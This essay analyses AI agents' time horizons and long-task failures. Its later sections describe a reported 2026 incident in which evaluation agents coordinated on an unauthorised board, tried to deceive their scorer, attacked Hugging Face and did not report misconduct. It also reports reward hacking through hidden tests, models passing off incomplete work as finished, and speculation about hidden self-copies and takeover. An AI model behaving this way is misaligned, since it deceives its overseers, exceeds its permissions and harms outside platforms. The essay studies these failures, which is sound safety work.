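In August 2025 METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. By November 2026 the longest horizons had reached about a human working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models at this level and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. These figures are based on METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer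 tasks because the older set had become unreliable above 16 hours.

METR's update also covered work that a computer cannot easily check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a week-long horizon on checkable software tasks may therefore do much worse on a week of open-ended research.

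A time horizon differs from a planning horizon, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent with a time horizon of a week does not necessarily work for a week, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. If the agent earns one reward for the finished task, the whole task is a single episode, and a reward-seeker that gave no weight to anything afterwards would still have reason to do the early steps well. An agent would show concern for the far future only if it accepted a worse result on the current task for the sake of something beyond it, which the time horizon does not measure.

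Greater reliability alone can lengthen an agent's horizon. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability q, and one mistake ruins the task. It has an even chance of finishing a task of n steps when qⁿ is one half, so n is about 69 if q is 99% and about 693 if q is 99.9%. Reducing mistakes by a factor of ten therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer without changing the agent's goals.

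A longer horizon still matters for safety, because an agent that can do a week's expert work in one episode can also do far more harm in that episode and cheat in more elaborate ways. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one case the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests, which looks like multi-step reward hacking. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

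### How long tasks go wrong

In practice, a model's mistakes are not independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models all the knowledge and plans they needed, so that they only had to carry out the steps. The models were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before each answer greatly reduced it. An agent with this problem may seem to have lost interest in its goal when it is only continuing a pattern of mistakes in its context.

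*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine business over a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some became absorbed in irrelevant problems and rarely recovered. These collapses did not clearly coincide with when a model's memory filled up.

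Running a shop resembles deception more than answering a questionnaire does, because the agent must spend money now to earn it back later. But the delay falls within a single run, so a model can make a profit without caring about anything after the run ends. The models in the original test are also far less capable than current ones, so their collapses are weak evidence of how often a model would fail today.

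Some failures of newer models on long tasks look more like the result of a short-sighted aim. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described Ryan Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early, left out the difficult parts and presented the work as complete. They made excuses when another AI pointed out what was missing, but when a person asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted at once that they had not.

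Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". It resembles reward-seeking, but Greenblatt attributes much of it to a mixture of habits that did well in training, not to one coherent aim. For example, Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of room for more text, perhaps because training had penalised long answers or attempts that ran out of room. The account comes from one researcher's unusually demanding use of the models. It shows that a system can do long tasks and still favour looking good at the end, even when the user will soon discover the truth. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce the problem within a year.

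### The July 2026 incident

The agents in these tests worked alone or with helpers they had been given. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym with at least tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

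Most of the trouble began with tasks that the agents could not do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. The agents soon worked out what the correct answers must be. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by forbidden means, so they looked for a way to deceive it. The scorer made no such check, and an agent that had just submitted its answer would have passed.

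Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons stated by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. Many gave several reasons. The main reason was learning about the scorer for around 60 agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30. OpenAI describes the agents more simply as looking for solutions. The two accounts overlap, since records of earlier attempts could have helped agents learn about the scorer or find solutions.

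Although these aims were all tied to one evaluation, they led hundreds of agents to act together. Each agent with an impossible task needed a general way to get a pass, so one agent's discovery could help all the others. Even agents with selfish aims would have had a reason to pool their findings. A short horizon does not prevent this, because the benefit can arrive before the episode ends.

The agents also did not report the misconduct to a person. In theory, a short-sighted system might report other systems' misbehaviour if reporting earned it a reward, but these agents had no such reward. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One agent considered reporting some exposed credentials but concluded that this was not its task. The system at the chemical plant would ignore the faulty valve for the same reason. Many agents recognised that the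 attack was outside their instructions, and a few held back from particular actions on ethical grounds, but agents with such doubts usually continued.

### Giving up one's own score

Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others learn about the scorer. They would have stopped running before any benefit arrived, so an agent that sought only its own reward in its own episode should have refused.

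Many of these volunteers had little to lose. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that were near the end of their allotted work or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. The agent that had proposed one kind of experiment withdrew after calculating that running it would put its own task at risk for little gain. Another agent still had a lot of work left and objected that it would lose its chance. But it already believed the scorer would fail it, and it agreed after its peers urged it to go ahead, reasoning that its "own utility maybe already near zero". Wijk and colleagues also found that agents did not seem to leave the work to others, although each could have used the results without contributing.

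*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a forum post, suggests that the agents had learned this during training in groups that shared a reward. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of passing, and one can give up its own attempt and instead run an experiment that doubles the other four's chances. The expected number of passes would rise from 1 to 1.6, and the group average from 0.2 to 0.32. If training rewards each agent only for its own pass, volunteering lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.2. If training rewards a weighted average of the agent's own result and the group average, volunteering raises its expected reward when the group average has more than 62.5% of the weight. OpenAI used a mixture of this kind years earlier to train a team of agents for the video game Dota 2.

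Several agents that share one reward are in a single episode, so a sacrifice learned in this way would not require them to care about what happens after the episode. They would only have to carry the habit into an evaluation where they no longer shared a reward. OpenAI supports part of this explanation. It trains models to work together through an official tool, and believes this training led them to collaborate without permission. In rare cases, agents had already found unofficial channels during training, and training had reinforced their use. But OpenAI does not say that the agents shared rewards.

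A commenter on the post proposed that the agents had learned to follow instructions they found in their surroundings. Helpers that work for a coordinating agent often don't need to know how their part contributes to the whole, so training might teach them to obey without asking. If so, agents should sacrifice more when others press them harder, whereas under the shared-reward explanation they should sacrifice more when they expect the group to gain more. The commenter found examples of both. Some agents acted under pressure from recruiters, while others volunteered before anyone had asked and called it altruism.

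*Liquid intelligence*, another forum post, suggests that the agents did not clearly distinguish themselves from one another. Training rewards text that completes a task, regardless of who wrote the earlier parts, so a model may treat another agent's notes as its own unfinished work. The collective would then be one fragmented agent, so no part of it would be making a sacrifice. This resembles the earlier suggestion that a model may pursue reward for every copy that shares its weights. But some agents did distinguish their own interests from their peers', since they worried about losing their own chance.

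It is impossible to tell from the records which explanation is right. Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behaviour arose in training, and they had to use copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable or made the coordination look more impressive than it was. They studied only agents that had found the board, a small minority of those in the evaluation. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, and found that similar intrusions can be over a hundred times rarer when agents work with the instructions and software that its customers use.

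### Work that outlasted its workers

Cotra (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some of the projects lasted several agents' "lifetimes". The agent that started the board was running out of time when a copy with the same task and far more time appeared. It gave its notes to the copy, which then directed work by hundreds of agents. Limiting how long each agent ran therefore did not limit how long the project lasted. Critics of myopic systems had warned of something similar, arguing that a system made of many short-sighted parts might itself be far-sighted.

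However, the agents did not plan very far ahead. The project lasted days, and its goal was still to pass the evaluation. When one leading agent found no sign that Hugging Face's computers could help with that, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. The agents also made little effort to hide from people, as opposed to the scorer. Cotra nevertheless considers the incident more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and thinks that agents may soon be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company.

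The planning came from a few agents with a great deal of time, which set the goals, divided up the work and recruited volunteers. During its active periods, the copy that had inherited the notes sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. This fits the critics' view that a long plan requires something that reasons about distant results. But wanting to pass one test was enough to make these planners organise work that other agents would finish, so they did not need distant goals of their own.
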